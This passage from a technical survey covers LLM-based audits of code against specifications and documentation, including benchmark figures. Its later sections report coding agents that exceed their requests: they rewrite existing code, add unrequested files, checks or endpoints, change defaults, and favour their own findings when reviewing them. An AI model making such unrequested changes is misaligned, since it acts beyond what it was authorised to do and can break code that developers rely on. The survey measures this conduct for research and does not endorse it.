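5. A model tries to prove, in ordinary reasoning and not formal mathematics, that each property holds. Where the proof fails, it tries to construct an attack that exploits the gap.
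6. A final review discards a finding only if nothing calls the faulty function, if the attack depends on data from a trusted source, or if the problem is out of scope.

The fifth phase requires a proof because 88 percent of the reports from an earlier prototype, which only prompted the model to find bugs, were wrong. A property gives the model a definite claim to confirm or refute.

Kamba and colleagues tested this version on ten programs from the contest, seven clients and three libraries, written in six programming languages. They checked all ten against the same properties, so the results show which programs follow each rule. One property required certain limits to come from the official schedule whenever the network upgrades. Three clients took them from their own default settings and failed, while a fourth, Nimbus, read the schedule and passed.

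### How many of the contest's defects SPECA found

The contest had published its results, so Kamba and his colleagues could use them as an answer key. The table shows how each version did on defects of Low severity or above.

| Version of SPECA | Defects found |
|---|---|
| Contest entry, 2025 | 1 of 15 |
| Re-run for the February paper, consensus clients only | 3 of 11 |
| April version, with the properties it generated | 8 of 15 |
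| April version, with seven hand-written properties added | 15 of 15 |

Only the first row comes from an audit in which nobody knew the answers. The seven hand-written properties each led to a defect that the automatic ones had missed, but they come from an experiment after the contest, so the known answers may have influenced them. The 15 out of 15 result shows that the later phases can confirm a violation once someone has stated the right property. Eight out of 15 is a better estimate of what SPECA can do by itself, but even that may be high, because the researchers redesigned the system after studying their failures in this same contest.

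The hand-written properties mostly concerned cryptography and rules about how the software changes state over time. Writing them takes expert knowledge or a comparison of several specifications, but the same properties can be reused for every client. That may justify the effort for an organisation that audits many implementations of one standard, while a team with a single program would have to do all of that work for one audit.

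The April version reported 102 problems, and the final review cut these to 72. Of the 72:

- 19 matched one of the 15 contest defects, often several to a defect
- 24 were other real problems, mostly minor
- 5 were plausible but unconfirmed
- 24 were false alarms

Kamba and colleagues report a precision of 66.7 percent, which counts the five unconfirmed reports as correct. Counting them as incorrect lowers it to 59.7 percent. The review had discarded 20 false alarms and 10 reports of real but minor problems. The experiment cost $400 to $620 in model fees, or roughly $30 for each contest defect.

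The researchers traced the causes of 16 of the 44 false alarms present before the review. Eight came from wrong ideas about what to trust, even though this version had an explicit model of trust. Six came from misreading the code, for instance by overlooking a check that was there. Two came from ambiguous wording that the developers understood differently, and the final review caught neither of those. The paper's abstract attributes all the false alarms to these three causes, but the researchers did not analyze the other 28 in the same way.

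### New defects, and one that probably wasn't

Kamba and colleagues also report four defects that were absent from the contest's findings and that developers later fixed. Three are in clients. Lodestar had reversed logic and a missing check, Nimbus had an unchecked array access, and Prysm had a wrong parameter and a missing check.

The fourth, which the paper presents as its most striking discovery, is in the cryptographic library c-kzg-4844. The library removes duplicates from a list of commitments and should then use the shortened list to compute a challenge, a value that the proof has to answer. It used the original list instead. According to the paper, no accepted submission in the contest had mentioned this error.

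That seems to be a mistake. Kamba and Sannai's February paper lists a High-severity contest finding, number 203, about a weak challenge computation in the same library's batch verification. The April paper includes number 203 among the 15 contest defects that SPECA recovered. The security company Aikido (2025) published a record on 8 October, while the contest was still running, that describes the same confusion between the two lists and names the version that fixes it. So SPECA probably found three new defects on Ethereum, and its detection of the fourth counts as recall.

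The same system also audited 15 C and C++ projects, using their interface documentation in place of a standard. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its precision was 88.9 percent, and it reported 12 bugs missing from the existing answer key. The evidence for such extra bugs comes mostly from the researchers' own review. Of eight fixes they sent to developers, two received outside support, two turned out to address false alarms, and four were still open.

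Kamba and colleagues conclude that stronger models keep more closely to the stated properties, so the quality of those properties will increasingly limit what an audit can find. The Ethereum result supports this, since adding seven hand-written properties nearly doubled recall. The figures from the C and C++ projects are less convincing. Sonnet 4 found more extra bugs than Sonnet 4.5 (18 against 12), which fits this explanation, but DeepSeek R1 had the lowest precision of the three models and found the fewest extra bugs (7).

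### One agent for each requirement

The security company Trail of Bits publishes a procedure for such audits, *Spec-to-Code Compliance*, as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The procedure is meant for any code with documents that describe what it should do, such as a standard, a design note or a blockchain project's whitepaper.

The workflow splits the documents into single requirements and gives each one to a separate agent. To judge a requirement properly, an agent has to read the code that enforces it, the functions that code calls, and the functions that call it. Trail of Bits argues that an agent with thirty requirements will check the first few thoroughly and give merely plausible answers for the rest. A reader can't tell the difference from the transcript, because an agent reports the same way whether it read a function or relied on a promising function name.

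When an agent reports a divergence, other agents try to refute it. One rereads the code and another rereads the document, and the workflow drops the finding if either refutes it. The workflow uses separate agents because Claude tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them.

Trail of Bits' *spec-to-code-compliance*, an earlier version for blockchain projects, used a single agent for the entire job, with instructions to be exhaustive and "non-hallucinatory" and to keep investigating until its confidence reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The current version relies less on such instructions. Each agent must record on a form which lines it read and which searches it ran.

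Every requirement receives one of six verdicts. For the refund service's $500 rule, they could look like this:

- Implemented: every way of issuing a refund above $500 requires a manager's approval.
- Partial: refunds through the website require approval, but refunds through the telephone team's tool don't.
- Contradicted: the service asks for approval only above $5,000.
- Stronger than the specification: the service asks for approval above $300.
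- Absent: the agent searched for an approval step and found none.
- Undecidable: the specification says only that "large" refunds need approval.

"Absent" corresponds to a missing implementation and "contradicted" to an incorrect one. "Partial" can be either, depending on what the code does on the path where the rule fails. "Stronger than the specification" is close to an extraneous implementation. Trail of Bits warns that such a constraint may work well today, but with no indication to the next programmer that other code depends on it.

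Trail of Bits considers "partial" usually the most serious verdict in a report. If an approval step for large refunds is missing everywhere, the first attempt at a large refund reveals the omission. If it is missing only from the telephone tool, the website's tests pass, a search for the approval code succeeds, and a reviewer who stops there will mark the rule as implemented. The Babel bug was similar, in that the router handled a lost route correctly when another usable route remained and failed only in the rarer case that the RFC singles out. The argument is based on how defects survive testing, and the Trail of Bits page has no data on how often partial implementations turn out to be the worst ones.

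The workflow also leaves a person to judge how much a problem matters, because the verdict alone doesn't show this. For example, an "absent" verdict is a finding when it applies to a mandatory rule, but not when it applies to a sentence about future plans.

The workflow looks for extraneous implementations in a separate pass that starts from the code, as Liu and colleagues' Dude does, and lists behaviour that no document mentions.

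The page reports only one result, from a test of whether Claude hands the work over to the separate agents. Claude did so in every run with the plugin and in none without it. The page gives no figures for recall, precision or cost, or for how often the refuting agents reject a true finding. RFCAudit's results suggest that a second review removes many false alarms but also some real bugs, though in that case the same agent reviewed its own work. Letting either of two agents drop a finding could discard even more real bugs, and the page has no data on whether it does.

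### Evidence that something is absent

An agent can show that code is wrong by pointing to the faulty line, but a claim that an implementation is missing depends on how well the agent searched. The three systems support such claims in different ways.

RFCAudit relies on the summaries in its index to direct the agent to the functions that should meet the requirement. The agent can request related code before deciding. It briefly explains each verdict but isn't required to list the places it searched. If the summaries direct it to the wrong file, the final review will reconsider the same incomplete evidence.

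SPECA treats a failed proof as a possible violation. This makes it less likely to overlook a missing check, but code it failed to find can look like code that doesn't exist. Kamba and colleagues acknowledge that their tool for linking properties to code can miss code it can't reach by following names and calls. They also found that when a property claims too much and the tool misses a piece of code, the system produces confident but wrong reports.

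Trail of Bits requires an "absent" verdict to include every search pattern the agent tried and what each one returned. This record lets someone else judge the search, though it doesn't prove absence either. In the refund service, for example, it would show whether the agent had searched for "supervisor" and opened the payments program. Trail of Bits also lists the places where a check is most often overlooked, including a base class (shared code that other code inherits) and a caller that performs the check first.

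Running the program can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the names in the code. If the service pays out $6,000 without a manager's approval, the program breaks the rule on that path. Contestants in the Ethereum audit had to submit a working demonstration with any finding above the informational level. But a demonstration takes time to build. Kamba and Sannai attribute only one of their 17 accepted findings to generated tests, partly because setting up the test environments took a lot of effort.

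Claims that the code meets a requirement get less scrutiny than claims that it diverges. RFCAudit moves on to the next section once it decides that the code conforms, and Trail of Bits sends only divergences to its refuting agents. SPECA's description does include rechecking the assumptions behind a successful proof. A wrong "implemented" verdict is a serious error because it leaves nothing in the report for a person to question. An auditor could also have a second agent try to refute a sample of the "implemented" verdicts.

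### Who decides what counts as a defect

In these audits, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy is a defect, whereas researchers who plant a defect already know it is one. The decision depends partly on who makes it and what they care about.

For RFCAudit, two of the researchers judged each report and then sent the new bugs to the developers. Developers know the software best, but they are slow to reply. When they don't reply, the bug could be a false alarm or a low priority, or they may not have read the message.

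Independent judges assessed the contest's findings under rules designed for security. A Low defect had to affect more than 0.01 percent of the network, and a High defect more than a third. An informational finding counted only if the client's developers accepted it and changed their code, so a real departure from the specification could be ruled invalid if the developers chose not to fix it. Kamba and Sannai count five High defects and 101 valid findings, while Sherlock counts four and 99.

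SPECA also looks for security problems, and it downgrades a violation if it can't describe a plausible attack. In one C program, an earlier auditing tool reported a defect because the code never released some memory. SPECA dismissed it because the program shuts down immediately afterwards. This standard would be too narrow for an ordinary specification. A refund service that doesn't send the customer a required email violates the specification, even though no attacker gains anything.

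Recall against such a list, like Fagan's efficiency figure, doesn't count defects missing from the list. The contest had many participants and paid well for success, so its list is probably better than most, but SPECA's three apparently new defects show that it wasn't complete.

Sometimes the standard doesn't specify what the code should do. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for gaps in the standards for 5G mobile networks, such as missing instructions for handling a valid message that arrives at a certain moment. Experts accepted 185 of the model's 197 findings. In 60 cases, two existing 5G implementations behaved differently when the researchers tested them.

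Both implementations can comply with the standard in such a case. An agent that uses one of them as the reference for correct behaviour would report the other as a violation, though nothing in the standard would support the report. Trail of Bits' "undecidable" verdict fits these cases better because it attributes the problem to the standard.

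## Documentation compared with the code it describes

A published standard has authority over the programs that implement it, so an auditor who finds a mismatch normally reports it as an error in the code. A function's documentation has less authority. Programmers often copy it from a similar function or forget to update it when they change the code, so either the documentation or the code could be wrong when they disagree.

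*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes one error in documentation and one in code. In Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, one method checks how a string begins. Its documentation said that it ignored the difference between upper and lower case, but it doesn't, and the developers corrected the documentation. In Bogus, a C# library that generates made-up data, the documentation said that the code could produce a random number between any two limits, but the code crashed when the lower limit was very high.

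### Wrong statements and omitted details

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, sort disagreements between a function and its documentation into three kinds. If the documentation counts as the specification, they correspond to the three types in this report:

- Over-promise (missing implementation): the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks. In pandas, a Python data library, the documentation said a function recorded every successful use of a calculation tool. The function only set a test mode and cleared the earlier records.
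- Direct mismatch (incorrect implementation): the text and the code conflict. In Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services, the documentation said a method returned the highest index plus one, but it returned the highest index.
- Under-promise (extraneous implementation): the code does something that the documentation leaves out. In Tesseract, a text-recognition program, a function moves to the start of a list before fetching an item, and its documentation doesn't mention this.

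Since either side could be wrong, the DocPrism tool highlights the conflicting passages and explains the conflict, but leaves the correction to a developer.

DocPrism reports only the first two kinds, because they mean that either the text or the code contains an error. An under-promise often means only that the documentation leaves out details of the code, as documentation should. Under-promises are also very common. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90 to 97 percent of functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91 percent, in large part because the models reported undocumented details.

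Telling the model to leave these out hardly helped. In a trial on 52 Python functions, Llama still flagged 98 percent of them. DocPrism has the model fill in a form instead:

1. The model summarises the documentation and then the code.
2. It answers a yes-or-no question about each of the three kinds of disagreement. Where it finds one, it quotes the passage and explains the problem.
3. An ordinary program deletes everything the model entered under the third kind.

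The form has a separate heading for under-promises, so the model puts fewer of them under the other two. DocPrism flagged 14 percent of the same 52 functions, with a precision of 71 percent. The paper also reports a recall of 71 percent, but its other figures imply that DocPrism found five of six faulty functions, or 83 percent. Both recall figures are based on very few cases.

The main evaluation used 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects, with the documentation their developers had written.

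| Language | Functions | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 494 | 81 | 57 | 70 |
| Python | 500 | 93 | 61 | 66 |
| Java | 500 | 92 | 53 | 58 |
| C++ | 497 | 71 | 40 | 56 |

A function counts as confirmed if at least one report about it was right. The 211 confirmed functions are 11 percent of the total, which is a minimum because nobody examined the functions that DocPrism did not flag. For the same reason, the main evaluation gives no recall figure.

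DocPrism often made several reports about one function, and 256 of its 608 reports were wrong. Xu and colleagues sorted these by cause:

- In 48 percent, the model misread the code or the text. For example, it took a remark about how to use a function for a feature that the function had to implement.
- In 35 percent, it didn't know what another function did. One program printed bug information that it got from a function called "info", and the model couldn't tell whether "info" supplied it.
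- In 10 percent, it reported an under-promise that the filter should have removed.
- In 7 percent, it understood both sides but didn't see that they matched.

An agent that can open other files might avoid many of the errors in the second group. Reports in the third group, however, can describe the code accurately, and they count as false alarms only because DocPrism isn't meant to report extra behaviour. If a documented refund function also posted the customer's name to a chat channel, the filter would delete that finding along with the harmless ones. Finding extraneous implementations would mean keeping the third part of the form and sorting through many trivial entries.

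The evaluation also shows that tests on artificial mismatches can overstate a tool's precision on real code. C4RLLaMA, a model other researchers trained for this task, reached a precision of 83 percent on a dataset that pairs a method's new code with its old comment. On the 500 real Java functions, it flagged every one, and only 8 percent of the flags in a sample were correct. DocPrism's precision fell less, from 78 to 58 percent.

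### Running tests written from the documentation

CASCADE runs the code to find out whether it matches the text, in four steps:

1. A model lists the behaviours that a method's documentation describes and writes a test for each.
2. A computer runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing.
3. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the method without seeing the old one's body. The computer runs the same tests on this version.
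4. CASCADE reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

For the Commons Lang method, a useful test checks that "HELLO World!" begins with "hell". It fails on the existing code and passes on new code written from the documentation. If the model misunderstands the method and writes a test that requires the string to begin with every item on a list, the test fails on both versions and CASCADE ignores it. If a test passes only on the existing code, the new code is probably faulty, and CASCADE drops the whole case.

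Writing the tests from the documentation should also prevent the model from copying faults in the reference implementation into its checks. Running the method can expose a difference that is hard to see by reading it. In the Commons Lang case, the comparison happens several function calls deeper, and GPT-4.1 mini usually missed the mismatch when it only read the method and its documentation.

To build a test set, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 changes to Java projects, looking for ones in which a developer had corrected a false statement in the documentation without changing the code. They found 107 methods with such corrections and got 71 of them to run. Pairing these 71 methods with their corrected documentation gave 71 consistent pairs. Another 743 pairs came from methods in the same classes that the developer had not changed, for a total of 814, but nobody checked the 743 individually.

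A tool may flag a faulty pair for a reason unrelated to the fault, in which case it will probably flag the corrected pair too. Precision and recall don't test for this. Pair-wise fix precision does, by measuring the share of correctly flagged pairs for which the tool then accepts the corrected version.

The table compares CASCADE, which uses GPT-4.1 mini, with the same model answering a direct question. Precision appears twice, first for equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs and then for nine consistent pairs to every inconsistent one. All figures are percentages.

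| Method | Precision, 1:1 | Precision, 9:1 | Recall | Pair-wise fix precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" | 53 | 15 | 67 | 26 |
| "Is there an inconsistency?" | 56 | 10 | 54 | 37 |
| "Are they consistent?", with the whole class | 55 | 20 | 46 | 53 |
| "Is there an inconsistency?", with the whole class | 59 | 11 | 29 | 65 |
| At least three of these four answers agree on a fault | 61 | 17 | 37 | 69 |
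| CASCADE | 88 | 39 | 21 | 87 |

The first question produced the highest recall in the table, but the model also rejected three-quarters of the corrected versions, so much of that recall probably came from complaints about something else. CASCADE accepted 13 of the 15 corrected versions. The vote scored 92 percent on this measure according to the paper's text, but 69 percent according to its results table.

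CASCADE's second round of testing accounts for both its high precision and its low recall. On the balanced set, the first round alone found 41 mismatches and raised 27 false alarms, while the full method found 15 mismatches and raised 2 false alarms. The second round therefore discarded 26 real mismatches to remove 25 false alarms, which would be a poor tradeoff if half of all documentation were wrong. The tradeoff looks better when most documentation is right, because additional correct documentation produces more false alarms but no more real mismatches.

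DocPrism's results suggest that the 9:1 ratio is closer to that of ordinary projects, and at that ratio most of CASCADE's reports were wrong. CASCADE's 88 percent precision therefore doesn't show that it is more precise than DocPrism, whose 58 percent for Java was measured on functions in their natural proportions.

Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on current projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with an older model. In the nine projects where it found something, it made 30 correct reports and 44 false ones across about 7,750 functions. The researchers considered 13 of the correct reports serious enough to send to the developers, who have fixed 10. Many of the false reports arose because the documentation left something unspecified and the model's tests and new code contained the same wrong assumption. The second round can't catch these errors.

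CASCADE can detect undocumented behaviour only when it conflicts with a test. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function for setting a price also returned the difference between the old and new prices. The documentation didn't mention this, and CASCADE detected it because its tests expected the new price.

### Questions answered from the specification alone

CASCADE starts from the text, whereas *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) starts from the code. Its method is for companies that want to replace an old system and need a specification of what it does. The method treats the code as the standard from the outset, so any mismatch leads to a change in the specification.

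A fidelity probe is a question about the program's behaviour with an answer taken from the code. One model call answers the question from the specification alone, and another compares the two answers. In one example, the code gives a 15 percent discount on an order of exactly 1,000. There are three possible results:

- Agreement: the specification also leads to 15 percent.
- Contradiction: the specification leads to another figure, such as 20 percent. The method proposes correcting the requirement, or removing it if nothing in the code supports it.
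- Gap: the specification doesn't provide an answer. The method proposes adding a requirement.

Fidelity is the share of questions on which the answers agree. If the specification were the standard instead of the code, a contradiction would usually be an incorrect implementation and a gap would be an extraneous one. Missing implementations are harder to find with this method because the questions start from the code.

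The main test used CardDemo, a public credit-card application from Amazon Web Services. It covered 15 programs with about 12,000 lines of COBOL, an old business programming language. A model revised the specifications seven times, using new questions each time. Erata and colleagues measured progress on 911 questions that the model never saw. Fidelity rose from 0.59 to 0.89, as contradictions fell from 120 to 46 and gaps from 256 to 59. When a model revised the specifications by rereading the code, without any questions, fidelity reached 0.82.

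The score can rise when the specification gets worse. One requirement correctly stated that leaving the administration menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The answer taken from the code was wrong because it left out the effect of an instruction that sets the destination. The method changed the requirement to match this answer, and the question then counted as an agreement. An expert who checked 30 edits from the main test found that 5 introduced false claims. The expert also confirmed 119 of 120 answers taken from the code, so wrong answers were probably not the main source of bad edits.

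### What the human audit can show

Professional analysts independent of the researchers had reviewed the requirements of another system, a private one written in PL/1. Erata and colleagues compared the analysts' findings with the requirements that failed questions pointed to. These included 33 of the 43 requirements that the analysts had flagged (77 percent) and 374 of the 829 that they had not (45 percent).

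Erata and colleagues don't treat the 45 percent as a false-positive rate, because the analysts didn't look for every fault and some unflagged requirements may be incorrect. The comparison also used incomplete specifications. The software that assembled them left out passages for 18 of 21 programs and kept only 65 percent of the text overall. Some questions may have failed because the answer was in a missing passage.

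These problems make the 77 percent uncertain too. The comparison does show that failed questions pointed to flagged requirements more often than to others. But a team that followed up every failed question would have to review 407 of the 872 requirements, almost half. Fidelity probes therefore produce many more doubtful findings than CASCADE in order to miss less.

The rule for comparing answers counts an exact threshold as agreeing with a general statement that the program checks a limit. This avoids flagging every omitted detail, but a specification that mentioned only "a limit on refunds" could pass even if the code sets that limit at $500.

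People also disagree about which omissions matter. Five specialists reviewed 24 findings from a later run on CardDemo. A majority upheld 15 and rejected 7, and the vote was tied on 2. The specialists cast 34 of 35 votes for a genuine fault on seven findings about data and lookup rules, but they split 24 to 24 on ten about screens and navigation because they disagreed about what the new system should keep.

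Documentation written by people has the same kind of omissions. Erata and colleagues checked the official command documentation of Redis, a database, with 600 questions and found 242 gaps but only 13 contradictions. Most of the contradictions came from outdated or simplified descriptions. Like DocPrism's under-promises, many of the gaps may be details that the writers had no reason to include.

### Deciding which side is wrong

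In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) tested whether models can identify whether the documentation or the code is at fault. They took 456 Java methods and planted faults in the documentation, the code or both. They gave each method to seven models, along with its documentation and the start of a test, and asked the models to report conflicts and rank the sources by reliability. They also told the models not to assume that either the documentation or the code was right.

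The models detected faults in the documentation far more often than faults in the code. Detection rates, minus each model's false alarm rate on the original methods, were 55 to 77 percent for documentation faults and 14 to 43 percent for code faults. The false alarm rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-4o to 39 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since real documentation often contains mistakes.

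The rankings were worse. Ulfat and colleagues scored them with a correlation that is 1 when a model consistently ranks the faulty source lower and about 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the fault. The best score was 0.33 for faulty documentation, and no model scored above 0.10 for faulty code. The low scores may be partly unavoidable, because a method and its documentation don't always contain enough evidence to show which one somebody changed.

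Coding agents tend to follow an instruction file even when it conflicts with the existing code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file, which agents read before starting work, specified one coding convention while the existing code used another, such as "print" in the file and a logging tool in the code. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90 percent of their choices followed the file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

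This reversed when the agents were given one extra sentence instructing them to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list every inconsistency they found. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4 to 91 percent, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the model receiving the documentation file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower.

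The sentence didn't make the agents better at judging whether the code or the file was right. The file was out of date in all 40 projects, so following the code was always correct. In a project with faulty code, the same sentence would probably lead an agent to preserve the fault. An auditor who wants an agent to find mismatches should therefore ask for a list of them and forbid edits to both the code and the file.

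The agent can still gather evidence for the person who decides whether the code or the documentation is wrong. The project's history shows which changed last, though the latest change may itself be the mistake. *READU* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a recent change and searches the repository for documentation that the change has made outdated. A third document can also provide evidence. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one repository, planted 20 errors in the documentation, each of which contradicted another document, the project's folders or its history.

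In the refund service, the specification might require approval for refunds above $500 while the code requires it only above $5,000. A recorded decision to raise the limit would suggest that the specification is out of date, and a recent staff handbook that still gives $500 would suggest that the code is wrong. If the agent finds neither, it should report both figures without deciding which is correct.

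## Code that the specification did not ask for

When the specification gives $500 and the code gives $5,000, a reviewer can quote both figures and leave the decision to someone else. The reviewer can quote only the code for the refund service's bulk endpoint, because the specification doesn't mention bulk refunds. Whether the endpoint is a misalignment depends on how the reviewer interprets that omission.

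### Two readings of silence

In ordinary software, code that the specification doesn't mention can be necessary or harmful, so it makes no sense to forbid all of it or allow all of it. For example, a specification might not mention the code that opens the database connection, which the service needs, or rule out code that emails every customer's refund history to a stranger.

The definition of an extraneous implementation used so far lies between the two: the specification neither requires nor implies the code. That leaves the reviewer to decide what the specification implies, which is easier for some additions than for others. An agent might add any of these to the refund service:

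- A helper function that converts dollars to cents. The specification requires it by implication if the refund code calls it.
- Input validation. Rejecting a refund of minus $50 follows from any sensible idea of a refund. Rejecting refunds on orders more than 90 days old is a new business rule that nobody authorised.
- Logging. A line in an internal log when a refund fails is harmless, but a line containing the customer's card number is not.
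- An extra endpoint, such as the one for bulk refunds. This is unauthorised, because it gives other programs a power that no requirement mentions.
- A changed default. Suppose refunds go to the customer's card by default, and an agent that is adding the email feature switches the default to store credit. The request didn't mention the default, but a request to add one thing normally implies leaving the rest alone, so this is unauthorised too. A reviewer would need the earlier code or an older specification to notice it.

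Validation and logging can each be acceptable or not, so the type of addition doesn't settle the question.

The chosen reading also determines what belongs in a test's answer key. Suppose the service contains 12 additions: the bulk endpoint, the changed default, and ten others that are helpers, log lines or routine checks. One agent reports only the first two, and another reports all 12.

| Reading | Items in the answer key | Agent with 2 reports | Agent with 12 reports |
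|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | recall 17%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 100% |
| Required or implied | 2 | recall 100%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 17% |
| Loose | 0 | every report a false alarm | every report a false alarm |

Each agent's reports are the same in every row, but which agent scores better depends on the reading. An agent that doesn't know which reading applies can lose marks for a sensible guess.

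### Tracing each change to the request

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, put the middle reading into practice when they built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks that tests whether coding agents write secure code. Each task asks for a feature that developers once wrote with a security hole and later repaired. Three agents helped to prepare it:

1. The first deleted the feature from the version of the code before the repair.
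2. The second wrote a feature request from the deleted code, without mentioning security.
3. The third compared the request with the repaired code and looked for anything excessive.

The third agent's instructions define excessive implementation as code "that the task description does not require or imply as necessary". The agent first had to work out the unwritten details of the task. It then checked every changed block and counted it as excess if it couldn't trace the block to the task or to a reasonable inference from it. The agent gave a single yes or no for the whole change, with a short explanation.

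Zhao and colleagues used this check to make the tasks fair, since an agent can reasonably lose marks for omitting a security measure only if the request implies that measure. When the third agent found repaired code that the request did not cover, they had the first two agents delete a larger part of the feature and write a new request. They repeated this until the request covered all the repaired code. An auditor instead keeps the specification fixed and reports the excess code.

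In SusVibes, validating untrusted input can count as required by implication even though the request never mentions security. About 420 of 450 candidate tasks made it through the deletion, the writing of the request and the check for code that the request doesn't require. That figure doesn't show how often the check was right, because candidates could fail at any of the three steps and the check could have missed code it should have flagged.

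### Extra edits and the exception for required code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues removed the bodies of functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them from a description. An agent then carried out a further task twice, once starting from the rewritten code and once from the developers' original code. It usually did worse with the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

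To find out why, the researchers had a language model compare the two versions and sort the differences into ten categories. One category, "extra edits", applies when the rewritten functions behave compatibly with the originals but the agent also changed other functions or files unnecessarily. It excludes code that the rewritten functions mechanically require (the imports they use, the helpers they call and the types they refer to) and changes that have an equivalent in the developers' version.

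Under this rule, a reviewer only has to check whether the required code calls the helper function, and doesn't have to guess what the specification implies. The rule works less well for additions inside a required function. The researchers labeled such changes separately, using "input gating" for an added or removed input check, "silent fallback" for a default value that replaces missing data, and "external effects" for changes such as an added log call.

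The model had to assign one main label to each comparison, and every label for changed behaviour took priority over the label for extra edits. If an agent added an input check and also rewrote an unrelated file, the main label would record only the check. A count of main labels would therefore understate how often agents make extra edits.

A person reviewed 50 of the model's labels and agreed with the model in 48 cases about whether the difference concerned input checks and error handling. This 96 percent agreement doesn't measure how reliable the "extra edits" label is. The reviewer also saw the model's label and reasoning before deciding, which probably made agreement more likely.

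The results suggest that added validation may be harmful. In 405 cases, the further task succeeded on only one of the two versions of the code, the agent's or the developers'. Among these cases, the odds that the developers' version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had changed the input checks or error handling. In one TypeScript project, an agent gave an option on the screen a "disabled" property that the original lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. In the next task, the agent kept this property and applied it to a new option, and all nine tests for that task failed. The agent's first version had passed the project's existing tests, since the researchers kept only versions that did.

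### Counting every difference from the original

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes a much stricter approach. Its benchmark has about 7,400 tasks with narrow instructions, such as completing one function, running a function, or moving one to another file. A program then compares the agent's files with the originals to find changes the agent wasn't asked to make.

The table gives the percentage of runs with each kind of change for four agents. "Preserved code" is code the agent should have left alone.

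| Agent | Changed preserved code while writing a function | Created an unrequested file while writing a function | Created an unrequested file while running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents (GPT-5) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 21.0 |
| Agno (GPT-5) | 15.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.2 | 4.7 | 79.0 |

Three of these agents use the same model, so much of the variation comes from the software around the model. All the models are more than a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

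The 79 percent may be less alarming than it looks, because Do and colleagues describe the unrequested files in these tasks as test and drafting scripts. A request to test a function arguably implies writing test code, so many of these files would count as requested under a looser reading. The first column may also be strict. It compares the agent's file with the developers' original, so an import or helper that the agent's solution needs could count as a change, whereas Patel and colleagues would exempt it.

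The highest rate of unrequested change in the function-writing tasks is 59.3 percent, for OpenHands with GPT-5 on a measure called "body change". In those tasks, where the function's code is supposed to be new, the program compares only the docstrings. The figure therefore shows agents rewriting documentation and does not measure extra behaviour.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged the four measures that the comparison program couldn't. To check its judgments, three annotators labelled 200 runs. The model agreed with the majority of annotators 88.6 percent of the time on average. It agreed 92.5 percent of the time on the measure closest to this section's subject, which is whether the agent made unnecessary changes to its computing environment, such as installing packages.

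### Why tests seldom reveal an addition

Tests written from the requirements can all pass even if the code exposes a bulk refund endpoint that the specification did not ask for. A test would fail only if someone had thought to rule out bulk refunds.

In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, two benchmarks in which a model edits existing code according to a written instruction, and examined how often the tests would detect changes that nobody asked for. They managed to run 91 of EDIT-Bench's 108 problems with a passing solution, and looked more closely at the 39 whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. In 23 of those 39 problems (59 percent), the tests would not have detected changes outside the requested edit.

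One problem asks for dropout, a technique that randomly ignores some of a neural network's signals during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, change the filter sizes elsewhere in the network, and still pass.

The 59 percent applies only to the problems with the lowest coverage. But even good coverage of the edited lines wouldn't show that the tests check anything else, and 56 percent of all tests in EDIT-Bench checked only the edited code. These judgments are approximate, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them and the researchers checked only some of its labels by hand. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that it would be better to introduce changes outside the edit and measure whether the tests fail.

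Tests catch unrequested removals better than unrequested additions. When one problem asked for a new method that saves a table, five of the twelve leading models deleted the existing method that prints one. A test that calls the old method will fail if that method is missing. The same test would pass if a model added an unrequested method, because an addition normally leaves the old methods working.

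CanItEdit also measures excess code, by counting changed lines that the tests never run. Like the coverage check in avionics, this count misses extra behaviour in lines that the tests do run. It could also lead a team to suspect code that the program needs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used tests to judge which parts of a change were necessary. The tests alone classed 33 percent of the developers' own code units as unneeded, but a strengthened check classed only 3 percent as unneeded. If the strengthened check is right, most of the code that the tests alone classed as unneeded was necessary.

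The same study suggests that line counts can overstate the amount of extra code. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Outside test files the ratio was only 1.09, and most of the agents' code was necessary. Line counts are also a poor guide to harm, since the bulk endpoint might take ten lines in a change of several hundred.

### What developers complain about

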